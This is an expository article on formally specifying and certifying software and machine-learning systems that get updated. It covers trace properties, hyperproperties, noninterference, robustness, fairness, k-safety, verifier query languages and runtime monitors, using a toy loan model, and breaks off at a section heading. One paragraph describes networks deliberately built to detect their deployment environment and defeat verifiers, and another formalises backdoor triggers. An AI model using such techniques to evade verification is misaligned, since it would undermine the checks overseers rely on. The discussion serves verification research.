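# Specifying and certifying properties of software and machine-learning systems that change

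## What are a specification, a system's semantics and a certificate?

Software verification is the study of how to show that a system does what it should. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes three inputs to verification: a model of the system ($S$), a model of the environment it runs in ($E$), and the property to check ($\Phi$). The answer is yes or no, and a no typically comes with a counterexample, which is an execution on which the property fails. Some tools also provide a proof with a yes, which other people can check.

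That answer is about the system as it was on the day of the check, and deployed systems usually change. Programmers patch code, and banks retrain credit models on newer loans. Any such change to a deployed system is an update. Other examples are changing the configuration, compressing a model so that it needs fewer computing resources, and fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset. After an update, the old proof is still correct for the old system. Whether it is relevant to the new one depends on what it established, about which mathematical object, and under what assumptions.

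### Semantics

The semantics of a system is a mathematical object that represents everything the system can do. Source code isn't suitable, because two programs with different text can behave identically. The choice of object depends on the kind of system.

The semantics of an ordinary program is usually a set of runs. A run, or trace, is one complete execution, written as a sequence of states. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, model a system as a non-empty set of infinite traces. If a program stops, they extend its trace by repeating the final state forever. The set has a run for every possible input and every choice the program leaves open, so it is usually far too large to write out, but one can still reason about it. For example, they consider a security policy that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. A system satisfies this policy exactly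 when no run in its set has a file read at one step and a network write at a later step.

A trained model is often simpler. A basic neural network keeps no history between inputs, so its semantics is a function, which Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, write as $f_w$, from inputs $X$ to outputs $Y$. The weights $w$ are the numbers that training sets. Training itself is a separate problem. Given $m$ labelled examples $(x_k, y_k)$ and a loss $\ell$ that measures how wrong the model is on one of them, the trainer searches for weights that minimise

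$$L(w) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \ell(w,(x_k,y_k)) + \lambda R(w),$$

where the last term penalises complicated models. Once the search stops, a verifier who cares only about $f_w$ can forget the examples. (Networks that do keep a state, such as recurrent ones, need the set-of-runs treatment again.)

Even "the function the network computes" is ambiguous. Many verification tools prove bounds on the output that exact arithmetic would give, but the deployed network runs in floating point, with rounding at every step. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, exploited this gap by building networks that detect features of the deployment environment, such as the order and precision of the operations, and change their behavior accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Because these networks were deliberately built to defeat verification, the result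 gives no estimate of how often an ordinary network would fail in this way. It does show that a proof about the network in exact arithmetic does not automatically hold for the network as deployed.

The third object is the training procedure. Running the same training code twice on the same data generally produces two different sets of weights, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are usually random. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) defines a learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ as a possibly random function from datasets to models, and *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) writes $\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{A}(D))$ for the distribution of models that the algorithm trains on a dataset $D$. So the semantics of a training procedure is a map from datasets to probability distributions over models. Both papers need this because they deal with unlearning, the removal of a record's influence from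 a trained model. Exact unlearning requires the model left after removal to have the same distribution as one trained without the record, and a single set of weights is not enough to determine that distribution.

### A loan model in two versions

A small example makes all of this easier to hold on to. Loan approval is a common one in the literature, and a toy version needs only three inputs: income $i$ and debt $d$, each between 0 and 10, and a postcode $p$ equal to 0 or 1. Suppose a bank deploys version 1 and later retrains it on newer loan records, which gives version 2:

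$$\text{version 1: } 2i - 3d \qquad\qquad \text{version 2: } 1.8i - 3d + 0.3p$$

Both versions approve an application when the score is 4 or more. An applicant with income 5 and debt 2 scores 4 under version 1 and gets the loan. Under version 2, the same applicant scores 3 or 3.3, depending on the postcode, and does not get the loan.

Each version is a function from $(i, d, p)$ to approve or refuse. The bank's software around it, which reads a form, computes the score and sends a letter, is a program with a set of runs. The routine that turned loan records into coefficients is a training procedure. If it uses randomness, a second attempt on the same records might have produced a coefficient of 1.79 where version 2 has 1.8.

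A specification is a precise statement of a property that a system should have. The bank wants two of them:

- Rule A: the model approves nobody with income below 2.
- Rule B: changing the postcode never changes the decision.

A single application and its decision can show that the system breaks rule A, but whether it breaks rule B also depends on the decision the same applicant would have received at another address.

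### Why learned systems are hard to specify

Both rules were easy to write because income, debt and postcode are already columns in a table. Most machine-learning tasks are not like that. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, discusses a pedestrian detector. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" fixes that, but the dictionary entry for "person" leads to "human", and the chain of definitions never reaches anything we could check against an image.

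They conclude that the training dataset must count as part of the specification, since examples are sometimes the only available statement of what the system is for. This seems right as a description of practice, but a dataset is an awkward specification. It defines the correct answer for only finitely many inputs, contains any mistakes its labellers made, and changes whenever someone adds records.

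One response is to leave the learned component without a full specification and write one for the whole system around it, as Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry proposed in a paper that first appeared in 2016. For example, the specification can require a moving car to keep a minimum distance from every object, regardless of what its camera software outputs. They also raised a second difficulty, that a learning system changes as it encounters new data. Verification therefore has to either allow for future changes in advance or be redone incrementally as they happen.

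Another response is to write the requirement in terms of data. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026; SDLC means software development lifecycle) defines an evaluation-led specification as a curated evaluation dataset, a list of quality measures, and a threshold for each measure. A system satisfies the specification when every measure meets its threshold. Such a specification is precise and a computer can run it, but it constrains only the system's behaviour on the evaluation data, and only through the chosen measures. If the dataset contains no applicant with income below 2, a loan model can pass and still break rule A.

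Ordinary software has a milder form of the same problem. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with unusually thorough proofs, warn that users may expect behaviour that the proved properties do not capture.

### The four parts of a certificate

A certificate is a checkable claim that a named version of a system satisfies a specification, together with the claim's assumptions and evidence. In law, certification usually means approval by an authority. Delseny and colleagues use the word in a broader sense that requires no external authority, which is the sense relevant to the technical questions. The nearest established engineering term is *assurance case*. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, follows the international standard ISO/IEC 15026-1:2019 and defines this as an auditable artifact that supports a claim with argument, underlying evidence and explicit assumptions.

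The version has to be identified exactly. SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a framework for securing software supply chains, describes a standard way to do this for files. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, identifies the file, and changing a single byte gives a different fingerprint. A signed statement then binds a claim to that fingerprint. The signature shows only who made the statement, so a false claim can have a valid signature. For a learned system, identifying one file is not enough, because behaviour depends on all six components of Alenezi's configuration together: the code, a snapshot of the data, the definitions of the input features, the model weights, any prompt, and the execution environment.

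The property is the specification that this version satisfies. A certificate has to state the version and the property together, so "seL4 is verified" is not yet a certificate. The seL4 kernel runs on many kinds of hardware, and seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists what its developers have proved for each. For the Sabre Lite, an ARM board, the list includes functional correctness (the code does what its formal specification requires), integrity (programs cannot change what they have no right to change) and confidentiality (information does not flow where it shouldn't). For the IMX8MM-EVK, a board with the same processor architecture, it includes only functional correctness.

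Assumptions are whatever the argument takes for granted. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists several, including working hardware and the correctness of about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. The developers also assume that no device bypasses the processor to overwrite the kernel's memory. The confidentiality proof is further limited by its choice of semantics. Its hardware model leaves out timing, so the proof does not cover a secret that leaks through how long an operation takes. The developers think that listing the assumptions reduces the work of trusting the system from reading many thousands of lines of code to examining a few specific items, and that these items are where faults can still occur.

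Evidence is what lets someone else check the claim. For seL4 it is mainly a proof that a computer has checked. For most learned systems it is a set of test results, and then the claim can only be statistical. Alenezi describes a validation gate, a procedure that accepts or rejects a candidate system $c$ on the basis of a finite sample. The gate is sound at level $\delta$ if

$$\Pr[\text{accept } c \mid c \text{ violates the specification}] \le \delta.$$

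At $\delta = 0.05$, a bad candidate passes the gate at most 5% of the time. The gate does not bound the probability that an accepted system is bad, because that probability also depends on what fraction of the candidates were bad.

A certificate for the loan model could be short. The version would be a hash of the scoring code together with the coefficients 2, −3 and 0, and the property would be rule A. The assumptions would be that income and debt lie between 0 and 10 and that the form records them correctly. The evidence would be a few lines of algebra covering that whole range.

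### What each kind of change disturbs

Suppose a programmer patches the loan software so that it approves scores above 4 instead of scores of 4 or more. The applicant with income 5 and debt 2 no longer gets the loan, even under the old coefficients. The hash no longer matches, so the certificate no longer identifies the system in use. The argument may need little other rework, because anyone can see which line changed and work out which steps relied on it.

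Retraining also changes the version. More seriously, the evidence for the old version no longer applies to the new one. The scoring program's code can stay the same, but the algebra for version 1 used the coefficient 2 and had no postcode term, so it is about a different function. With three coefficients, someone can redo the algebra in a minute. In a large network, retraining can change millions of weights at once, and there is no short list of differences to read. The change itself can still be treated as a mathematical object. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) defines an update mechanism as a map that takes a model, its dataset and the records to remove, and returns a new model, so one can state and prove properties of the map.

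Drift is a change in a system's data or environment while the system itself stays the same, and it affects the assumptions. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) separates two forms. Feature drift is a change in $P(X)$, the distribution of the inputs. For example, the bank starts to get younger applicants. Concept drift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, how outcomes depend on inputs. For example, in a recession, people default more often than last year's borrowers with the same income and debt. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a survey, uses "concept drift" for both forms.

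How much drift matters depends on the property. Both forms of drift can invalidate a claim that at most 3% of approved borrowers default. Rule A covers every applicant in the stated range, so neither a recession nor a younger clientele can affect it, but data from outside the range can. If another department starts recording savings as negative debt, an applicant with income 1 and debt −1 scores 5 under version 1 and gets a loan, although nobody has changed the model.

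The specification can also change. If the bank raises the minimum income in rule A from 2 to 3, the old certificate remains true of the old rule, but version 1 breaks the new one, because an income of 2.5 with no debt scores 5. The change also raises the question of which rule applies to applications already in the queue. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026), which deals with successive versions of a specification for a running system, judges each obligation under the version in force when the obligation arose, so the new version governs only obligations that arise after the switch. Alenezi's requirement on a maintained system accordingly allows both the configuration and the specification to change: at every moment $t$, the configuration deployed at $t$ must satisfy the specification in force at $t$.

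The practical reason for keeping the four parts separate is that few updates affect all of them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which covers machines such as robots and vehicles that contain learned components, argues that certifying a single snapshot before deployment suits such systems poorly, and that each safety claim should be explicitly linked to its own evidence and assumptions. If a new component still provides the guarantees that the rest of the system relies on, engineers may need to re-examine only that component. If the update changes the boundary between components, several claims that depend on that boundary can fail together. *Adaptive Domain Models* (2026) applies the same principle to individual results: a theorem about a family of cases extends to a new case once someone has checked that the case belongs to the family, while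 a number computed for one case has to be recomputed for the new one.

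## How does a property defined by an operator differ from a check on outputs?

The bank's two rules for its loan model are different kinds of properties. Rule A is that nobody with income below 2 gets a loan, and rule B is that changing the postcode never changes the decision.

Rule A is an output predicate, a yes-or-no condition on a single output, input-output pair or run. Rule B is an operator-defined property, a condition on how the system's behaviour compares with a transformed version of that behaviour. Here the transformation changes the postcode before the model scores the application. The literature has no settled names for the two kinds. Security researchers mostly write about trace properties and hyperproperties, which have exact definitions but don't correspond perfectly to these two kinds.

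### Trace properties and hyperproperties

Clarkson and Schneider define a trace property as a set $P$ of runs, the ones that the property allows. A system with the set of runs $T$ satisfies $P$ when all its runs are allowed:

$$T \subseteq P.$$

Access control, for example, requires that at every step of a run, the rights an operation needs are among those the system's access table gave the requester at the previous step. An auditor can check this from the log of that run alone.

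A hyperproperty $H$ is a set of sets of runs, which amounts to a list of allowed systems. The system satisfies it when its whole set of runs is on the list:

$$T \in H.$$

The extra level matters when the acceptability of one run depends on which other runs the system has. Noninterference, a confidentiality policy from the 1980s, requires that commands from high-clearance users have no effect on what low-clearance users observe. In Clarkson and Schneider's formalisation, a deterministic system that has a run $t$ must also have a run $t'$ with no secret inputs and the same public events. No run can therefore be allowed or forbidden without knowing whether the system also has the matching run.

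Their example of response times shows that a small change in wording can change the kind of requirement. "The mean response time in each execution is less than 1 second" is a trace property, while "the mean response time over all executions is less than 1 second" is a hyperproperty but not a trace property. Suppose 99 runs each have a mean response time of about half a second and one has a mean of 20 seconds. The slow run violates the first requirement, but the system satisfies the second because the mean over all 100 runs is about 0.7 seconds. If the system had far fewer fast runs, the same slow run would push the overall mean above 1 second.

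Every trace property $P$ has an equivalent hyperproperty, the set of all subsets of $P$, which Clarkson and Schneider call its lift. Knowing that a requirement is a hyperproperty is therefore not very informative. It is more informative to know whether the requirement is also a trace property, because if it is, one can judge each run separately.

### Testing the two loan rules

The loan model keeps no history, so a run is an application together with its decision. Rule A is the set of all these pairs except approvals with an income below 2. Both versions of the model satisfy it, because approval requires a score of at least 4 and an income below 2 always gives a lower score. With such an income, version 1 gives less than $2 \times 2 = 4$, since debt only lowers the score, and version 2 gives less than $1.8 \times 2 + 0.3 = 3.9$.

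Rule B is not a trace property. Suppose it were one, defined by a set $P$ of allowed pairs. A model that approves everybody satisfies rule B, since its decision never changes, so $P$ must contain every pair with the decision "approve". A model that refuses everybody also satisfies rule B, so $P$ must contain every pair with the decision "refuse". $P$ would then contain every possible pair, and every model would satisfy rule B, which is false.

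In version 2, the decision can depend on the postcode. An applicant with income 2.15 and no debt scores 3.87 at postcode 0, where the bank refuses the loan, and 4.17 at postcode 1, where it grants it. Checking for rule A can't reveal this, because the applicant's income is above the minimum and so both decisions comply. The postcode changes the decision only when $1.8i - 3d$ is at least 3.7 and below 4, which is true for less than 1% of the permitted combinations of income and debt.

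More generally, if every run of an unacceptable system is also a run of some acceptable system, then no check on single runs can express the property.

### Deleting the secret inputs first

The definition of noninterference above compares runs that a system already has. One can also state the policy by acting on the inputs. Pavlovic and Seidel (2025), in *Security Science (SecSci)*, a textbook, model a shared system as a channel $g$, a function from the history of everybody's inputs to the possible outputs. Their purge operator deletes from a history every input that the person who made the last entry has no clearance to see. Noninterference is the equation

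$$g \circ \text{purge} = g.$$

In words, deleting the secret inputs first makes no difference to the outputs.

Their example of a violation is an elevator that Alice and Bob share. Bob calls it to floor 1. If Alice last took it to the ground floor, Bob sees it arrive, and if she took it to floor 1, he finds it already there. So Bob can work out whether Alice is at home. Purging Alice's inputs reduces both histories to Bob's single call, which has only one outcome. That outcome can't match both of Bob's possible observations, so the equation fails for at least one history.

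Pavlovic and Seidel prove that the equation is equivalent to a pairwise condition, which requires any two histories with the same purged version to look the same to the person concerned. The equation implies this condition because it makes the outputs depend only on the purged history. The converse follows from comparing a history with its own purged version. Purging twice removes nothing more than purging once, so the two have the same purged version, and the pairwise condition makes their outputs equal. The equivalence therefore relies on the operator giving the same result whether it is applied once or twice. Pavlovic and Seidel call operators with this property projectors. Some useful projectors have nothing to do with secrets. For example, if the operator keeps only the most recent input, the same equation defines a channel without memory.

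For the loan model, a purge could set every postcode to 0. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, defines what he calls counterfactual fairness with an involution instead, which is an operator that restores the original when applied twice, such as a swap of postcodes 0 and 1. The swap and the purge give the same rule when there are only two postcodes, but with ten, the purge still compares every postcode with 0, while a single swap compares only the postcodes it exchanges. Both operators change only the postcode, so a model can satisfy either rule and still treat neighbourhoods differently through another item on the form that correlates with postcode.

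The transformation can act on the training data instead of the system's inputs. In definitions of unlearning and differential privacy, it deletes or replaces a record.

### An earlier framework and what it cannot express

Security researchers had proposed many variants of noninterference by the 1990s, and McLean tried to bring them into one operator-based framework. His operators, called selective interleaving functions, take two runs and return a third. Halpern and Petride (2018), in *Expressing Security Properties Using Selective Interleaving Functions*, define a system $\Sigma$ as closed under a set $F$ of these functions if, for every two runs $\sigma_1, \sigma_2 \in \Sigma$, some $f \in F$ gives

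$$f(\sigma_1, \sigma_2) \in \Sigma.$$

A security policy then becomes a choice of $F$.

A low-clearance user learns nothing if what they saw is compatible with anything the high-clearance user might have done. The strictest version of this condition, separability, requires that combining the low user's inputs and outputs from one run with the high user's from another always gives a possible run. Generalized noninterference is weaker because it keeps only the high user's inputs from the second run and lets their outputs differ.

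McLean concentrated on simple sets of functions that he called types. A run has four components (high input, low input, high output and low output). For each component, a type specifies whether the new run copies it from the first run, copies it from the second, or can have any value there. This gives $3^4 = 81$ types, and McLean showed that they cover separability, generalized noninterference and several other policies.

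Halpern and Petride proved that no type expresses nondeducibility on strategies, which requires that the low user learn nothing about the rule by which the high user chooses inputs. There is also no type for double generalized noninterference, which protects each user's inputs from the other, although there is a type for protection in each direction alone. This seems like a serious defect in a specification framework, since people often want two protections at once.

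Double generalized noninterference is weaker than separability, and a small system can satisfy the first without the second. Suppose that each run repeats one tuple of four bits forever, in the order (high input, low input, high output, low output), and that the system has all 16 possible runs except $(1,0,1,0)$. Combining the high user's bits from $(1,1,1,1)$ with the low user's bits from $(0,0,0,0)$ gives the missing run, so separability fails. Double generalized noninterference holds because protection in each direction leaves one output free, so two different runs would do, and at most one of them is missing.

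These impossibility results depend on the restriction to 81 types. If $F$ can be any set of selective interleaving functions, nondeducibility on strategies becomes expressible, and if there are also only countably many possible runs, so does every security property. But the last construction starts from the list of systems that satisfy the property, and Halpern and Petride point out that anyone who has the list can use it directly. They treat conjunction more naturally by letting a function return several runs instead of one.

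### Cases near the boundary

Checking rule A requires examining a single run, while checking rule B requires examining more than one. This is not a general difference between predicates and operators, because an operator-defined property is itself a predicate that a system either satisfies or doesn't. Halpern and Petride define a security property as a predicate on whole sets of runs.

Writing a property with an operator isn't enough to put it beyond output predicates, either. Take any trace property $P$, and let $\text{filter}_P$ be the operator that deletes from a set of runs every run outside $P$. A system satisfies $P$ exactly when

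$$\text{filter}_P(T) = T.$$

For rule A, the filter deletes approvals with an income below 2 and leaves both versions of the loan model unchanged. This operator-defined statement of rule A is valid but pointless, because the filter treats each run separately. The example also makes one of Pavlovic and Seidel's broader claims less surprising, namely that all the security properties from their earlier chapters, including access control, can be characterised as invariants. So the question for an operator-defined property is whether it reduces to an output predicate.

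Logicians use "operator" in yet another sense. Linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for describing single runs, has operators such as "always" and "eventually", which act on formulas rather than on the system. The formula "Always, if there is a request, there is eventually a response" combines these two operators and is still a trace property, because one can judge it on one infinite run at a time.

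Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski (2013), in *A temporal logic of security*, extended LTL to hyperproperties by adding quantifiers over runs. In their logic, HyperLTL, a formula begins with a sequence of A's ("for all runs") and E's ("for some run"). Putting one A in front of an LTL formula gives back the original trace property. With two A's one can write observational determinism, the requirement that a system appear deterministic to a low-clearance user:

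$$\mathrm{A}\,\mathrm{A}\;\; \text{low-equiv} \rightarrow \mathrm{G}\;\text{low-equiv}.$$

G is the "always" operator, and low-equiv means that two runs currently look alike to that user. So any two runs that look alike at the start must look alike forever. Noninterference becomes an AE formula, which requires that for every run there is another with the same public events and nothing secret. In both formulas, "always" means the same as in LTL, and the additional quantifier over runs makes them hyperproperties.

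The purged run in the AE formula has to be a run of the system itself. Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025) explain in *Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics* that HyperLTL quantifies only over the system's runs. This makes it awkward to require a system to respond to every possible input, since an input that the system never accepts doesn't occur in any of its runs. They add quantifiers over all conceivable runs.

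Robustness, the most studied property of neural networks, can fall on either side of the boundary. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, define local robustness of a model $f$ around an input $x$ as

$$\forall x'.\; \|x - x'\| \le \epsilon \implies f(x) = f(x').$$

This requirement compares two outputs, as rule B does, unless the correct answer at $x$ is known. If $x$ is a labelled image of a stop sign, for example, the requirement becomes "every input within $\epsilon$ of $x$ gets the answer 'stop sign'", which is an output predicate. *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, a set of lecture slides (Seshia, 2021), lists a condition of this sort around one given input as a trace property, which is correct provided that the answer is given too. If the answer is left open, a model that always answers "approve" and one that always answers "refuse" are both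 locally robust, so by the test from the loan example, no check on single runs can express local robustness.

The two can give different results after an update. Suppose an applicant has income 5.2, debt 2 and postcode 0, and income and debt can each vary by up to 0.05. Version 1 gives scores between 4.15 and 4.65 and approves throughout this range. Version 2 gives scores between 3.12 and 3.60 and refuses throughout. Both versions satisfy the formula for local robustness. If the bank had certified that version 1 approves every application in this range, version 2 would fail that check.

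Global robustness requires agreement between nearby inputs everywhere, so there is no known answer to substitute. In fact, with a yes-or-no decision and inputs that vary continuously, the exact version is useless. If a model approves one applicant and refuses another, one can go from the first to the second in steps smaller than $\epsilon$, and the decision must change at some step. Only models that give everybody the same answer pass. A common alternative bounds how fast a numerical output can change. A function is $K$-Lipschitz if

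$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le K\,\|x - x'\|$$

for all $x$ and $x'$. This is satisfiable, but it still compares two runs.

### Properties of models that take two runs to refute

Two runs are enough to show a violation of rule B or of the Lipschitz condition. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty $k$-safety if at most $k$ finite partial runs are always enough to show a violation, whatever else the system does. Their example for general $k$ is a system that stores a secret split into $k$ shares and must never output all of them, even across separate runs. A limit on the overall mean response time isn't $k$-safety for any $k$, because enough fast runs could always bring the mean back down.

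*Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to trained models with a specification language called Nomos. Its example is also a loan model. "A person with no income should be denied a loan" is 1-safety, since one decision can refute it. "If the model refuses a person, it must also refuse the same person on a lower income" is 2-safety. This second property is monotonicity in income, and both versions of the toy model have it because their income coefficients are positive. Wurm notes that regulation imposes such constraints in credit scoring and insurance pricing, where a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises.

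A Nomos specification has a precondition on the inputs, ordinary Python code that calls the model, and a postcondition on the outputs. For a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, the specification takes a record, adds between 1 and 10 felonies to make a second record, calls the model on both, and requires that the predicted risk not be lower for the second. The transformation can be more complicated than changing one column, such as blurring an image of a handwritten digit. In that case, the specification requires that if the model classifies the blurred image correctly, it also classifies the original correctly.

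Christakis and colleagues also specified a 20-safety property for a program that lands a simulated spacecraft. The transformation lowers the ground to give the program more time. Because chance affects each landing, the specification compares ten games from the original starting position with ten from the easier one, using matching random seeds, and requires at least as many successes from the easier start. Counting each property once per model, they specified 52 properties for eight models, and their tests found violations of 33.

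Individual fairness is another 2-safety property, although the name has at least two meanings. Dwork and colleagues, who introduced it, meant that similar people should receive similar treatment, which Wurm identifies as a Lipschitz condition. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) uses a definition closer to rule B, in which sensitive features such as gender or race should not influence the prediction. The paper also distinguishes fairness for one sample from fairness over a whole domain. Even if a check on one sample finds that a particular applicant would get the same decision at both postcodes, the applicant with income 2.15 could still be treated unfairly.

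Group fairness differs from both. Seshia describes it as requiring that the probability of a particular output be independent of certain features. A bank could satisfy it even if the postcode changes some individual decisions, as long as approval rates in the two postcodes are equal. Like the mean response time, it is a property of a whole population, so no single pair of applicants can show that it is violated.

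How strict should these comparisons be? Wurm gives the exact form of noninterference for a network $N$ as

$$\forall x, x'.\; x_P = x'_P \implies N(x) = N(x'),$$

where $x_P$ is the public part of the input. He argues that this is the wrong specification for a trained model. If the secret correlates with anything at all in the training data, the network will fail, typically by a margin far too small to matter. What practitioners want, he thinks, is that the output not depend appreciably on the secret. This seems right for numerical outputs, but the loan model shows the danger in relying on it for decisions. The postcode changes the score in version 2 by only 0.3, so the model would pass with a tolerance of 0.5 on the score. The applicant with income 2.15 would still get a loan at one address and not at the other.

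### What the query languages for neural networks can express

A verification tool can prove only properties that can be written in its input language. For neural networks, that language is usually VNN-LIB, which the tools in the annual verification competition VNN-COMP take as input. Alberti and colleagues show that a query in VNN-LIB 1.0 requires the output $y = f(x)$ to satisfy some linear inequalities for every input $x$ in a given box. Such queries can express rule A and local robustness with a known answer.

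The form allows only one application of one network. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) observed that VNN-LIB could not express hyperproperties without special tooling. The usual workaround was to merge two copies of the network into one larger network and check the property on that. Alberti and colleagues automate a version of this in their verification platform CAISAR. A user can write, for example, that the first outputs of two networks differ by at most 0.125 on all inputs between 0 and 1, and CAISAR edits the network graphs into a form that existing verifiers can handle. For the two loan models, the scores differ by $0.2i - 0.3p$, so they agree to within 2 over the permitted range but not to within 0.125.

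*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) identifies two drawbacks of merging. The verifier can't use what it works out about one copy when it analyses the other, and nobody deploys the merged file. Version 2.0 of the standard, announced in December 2025 (Daggitt, 2025, *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*), allows several networks in one query. An "equal-to" declaration marks a second copy of the same network, which is needed for monotonicity and global robustness. An "isomorphic-to" declaration marks a network with the same structure but different weights, such as a retrained version. The new standard also partly addresses the gap between exact and floating-point arithmetic. A solver may treat the network as a function on the real numbers only if the user has declared the type "real", thereby acknowledging that the answer may be wrong for the deployed network.

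The query for rule B declares the scoring network and an equal copy, gives both the same income and debt, and sets the postcode to 0 in one and 1 in the other. It asserts that one score is below 4 and the other is at least 4. The solver searches for an input that makes all the assertions true, so a solution is a counterexample to rule B. Version 1 has no counterexample, but an income of 2.15 with no debt is one for version 2. Replacing the equal copy with an isomorphic one would let the bank check whether any applicant gets a loan under version 1 but not version 2.

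Every VNN-LIB 2.0 query still has the form "does an input exist such that all of these assertions hold?", possibly with several inputs at once. Some properties don't fit this form. A backdoor, in Wurm's formalisation, is a trigger (for example, a small patch of fixed pixel values) that makes the network choose a particular class whatever the rest of the input is. Finding one requires asking whether a trigger exists such that *all* inputs carrying it get that class, and VNN-LIB 2.0 has no way to put "for all" inside "there exists". If there are only a few candidate triggers, one can run a separate query for each, asking whether any input that carries it gets a different class, but a patch of nine pixels with 256 possible values each already gives $256^9$ candidates, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$.

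## What can testing, monitoring and proof establish for each kind of property?

What a test, a monitor or a proof can establish about a property depends largely on how much evidence it takes to refute it. One application is enough to show that a model breaks rule A, and two are enough for rule B. Some requirements have no finite counterexample. If the bank promises that every application will eventually get an answer, an applicant who has waited a year can't show that the bank broke its promise, because the answer could still come.

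### Safety and liveness

Clarkson and Schneider describe a safety property as a trace property that forbids a "bad thing". The bad thing must show up in finite time, and nothing later can undo it. The policy against writing to the network after reading a file is a safety property, because once a program has done both in that order, every continuation of the run violates the policy. A finite beginning of a run that makes violation certain is called a bad prefix.

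An equivalent definition doesn't mention bad things. For a set $P$ of allowed runs, define the closure

$$\text{cl}(P) = \{\,t : \text{every finite prefix of } t \text{ is also a prefix of some run in } P\,\}.$$

The closure $\text{cl}(P)$ contains every run in $P$ and sometimes others. $P$ is a safety property exactly when $\text{cl}(P) = P$, that is, when $P$ contains every run whose finite prefixes can each be extended to a run in $P$.

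Suppose the bank requires that its software never send a letter before computing the applicant's score, and that every application eventually get a letter. A run in which one application waits forever breaks this requirement. But at every moment in that run, the software could still compute the score and send the letter, so each finite prefix has an allowed continuation and the run is in the requirement's closure. The requirement is therefore not a safety property. Its closure requires only that no letter be sent before the applicant's score is computed.

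The second half is a liveness property. A trace property is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states is the beginning of some allowed run.

Alpern and Schneider proved in the 1980s that every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. With the closure, the proof takes a few lines. Write $\overline{\text{cl}(P)}$ for the runs outside the closure. Then

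$$P = \text{cl}(P) \,\cap\, \big(P \cup \overline{\text{cl}(P)}\big).$$

The first set is a safety property because taking the closure a second time adds nothing. The second set is a liveness property because every finite prefix $m$ has a continuation in it. If some run in $P$ begins with $m$, that run is in the set. If none does, every run that begins with $m$ lies outside the closure and is therefore in the set.

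The split between safety and liveness is useful because they need different proofs. To prove safety, one looks for an invariant, a condition that is true at the start, stays true after every step and rules out the bad thing. For the bank's letters, the invariant could be "every letter sent so far has a score on file". To prove liveness, one looks for a quantity that can't fall forever but keeps falling until the good thing happens, such as the number of applications ahead in the queue. A proof can therefore establish a liveness property even though no test could refute it.

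### What finite evidence can refute

A single bad prefix refutes a safety property, and up to $k$ prefixes together refute a $k$-safety property. Finkbeiner, Haas and Torfah (2019), in *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties*, give an example using a form of noninterference that requires any two runs to have the same public outputs for as long as their public inputs agree. Two runs receive the same input at each of their first three steps, but one produces an output at all three steps and the other only at the first two. Neither prefix violates the property alone, but together they do, however the runs continue. Finkbeiner and colleagues write such a pair as a single sequence of state pairs, so that an ordinary finite automaton can read both runs in step and recognise the violation.

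Sometimes each violation can be shown with a finite number of runs, but no fixed number $k$ is enough for all of them. Clarkson and Schneider consider a system that can split a secret into any number of shares and must never output all the shares of a split. If a secret is split into 50 shares, showing a violation may take 50 runs, and there is no limit on the number of shares.

No finite observation can refute a liveness property, since by definition every finite prefix has an acceptable continuation. Some properties of whole systems can't be refuted this way either. Generalized noninterference requires certain runs to exist, and a tester who hasn't seen one of them can't conclude that it is missing. The limit on mean response time over all runs is just as hard to refute.

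The usual remedy is to set a deadline. "Every application gets an answer within 30 days" is a safety property, because a run in which an application is still open on day 31 has a bad prefix. Clarkson and Schneider similarly replace a requirement on response times with a limit on the slowest response in each run, which is a safety property. This limit is stricter than the original requirement, because a single slow response violates it.

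### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks a deployed system as it runs and raises an alarm when the system violates a specified property. It usually has access to only one run, up to the present. So it can safely raise the alarm only if every possible continuation of that run violates the property, and report success only if every possible continuation satisfies it.

Researchers call a property monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some further finite sequence of events would establish whether the property holds. Every safety property is monitorable. After any history, either some continuation leads to a bad prefix, which would show a violation, or none does, and the run is certain to comply. Some liveness properties are monitorable too. For example, the first letter sent establishes that "the software eventually sends at least one letter" holds. But "every application eventually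 gets a letter" isn't monitorable, because after any finite history it could still be satisfied or violated.

Rule A is well suited to monitoring. The monitor reads the income and the decision, and it can stop an approval letter to an applicant with income 1.5 before the letter goes out. A year without an alarm shows that the model didn't break rule A on any of that year's applications, but not what it would do with other applications.

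A monitor that judges each run separately can't detect violations of rule B, because no single decision breaks it. The monitor could store past decisions and wait for two applicants who differ only in postcode, but they may never turn up. It is better to call the model a second time with only the postcode changed and compare the answers. The monitor then has the same power as Clarkson and Schneider's observer of hyperproperties, who may reset the system at any time and start a new run.

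The second call is harmless because the loan model keeps no history. When a system does keep a history, the comparison has to be run on a copy. For example, nobody can rewind the elevator that Alice and Bob share to find out what Bob would have seen if Alice had stayed at home.

### Self-composition

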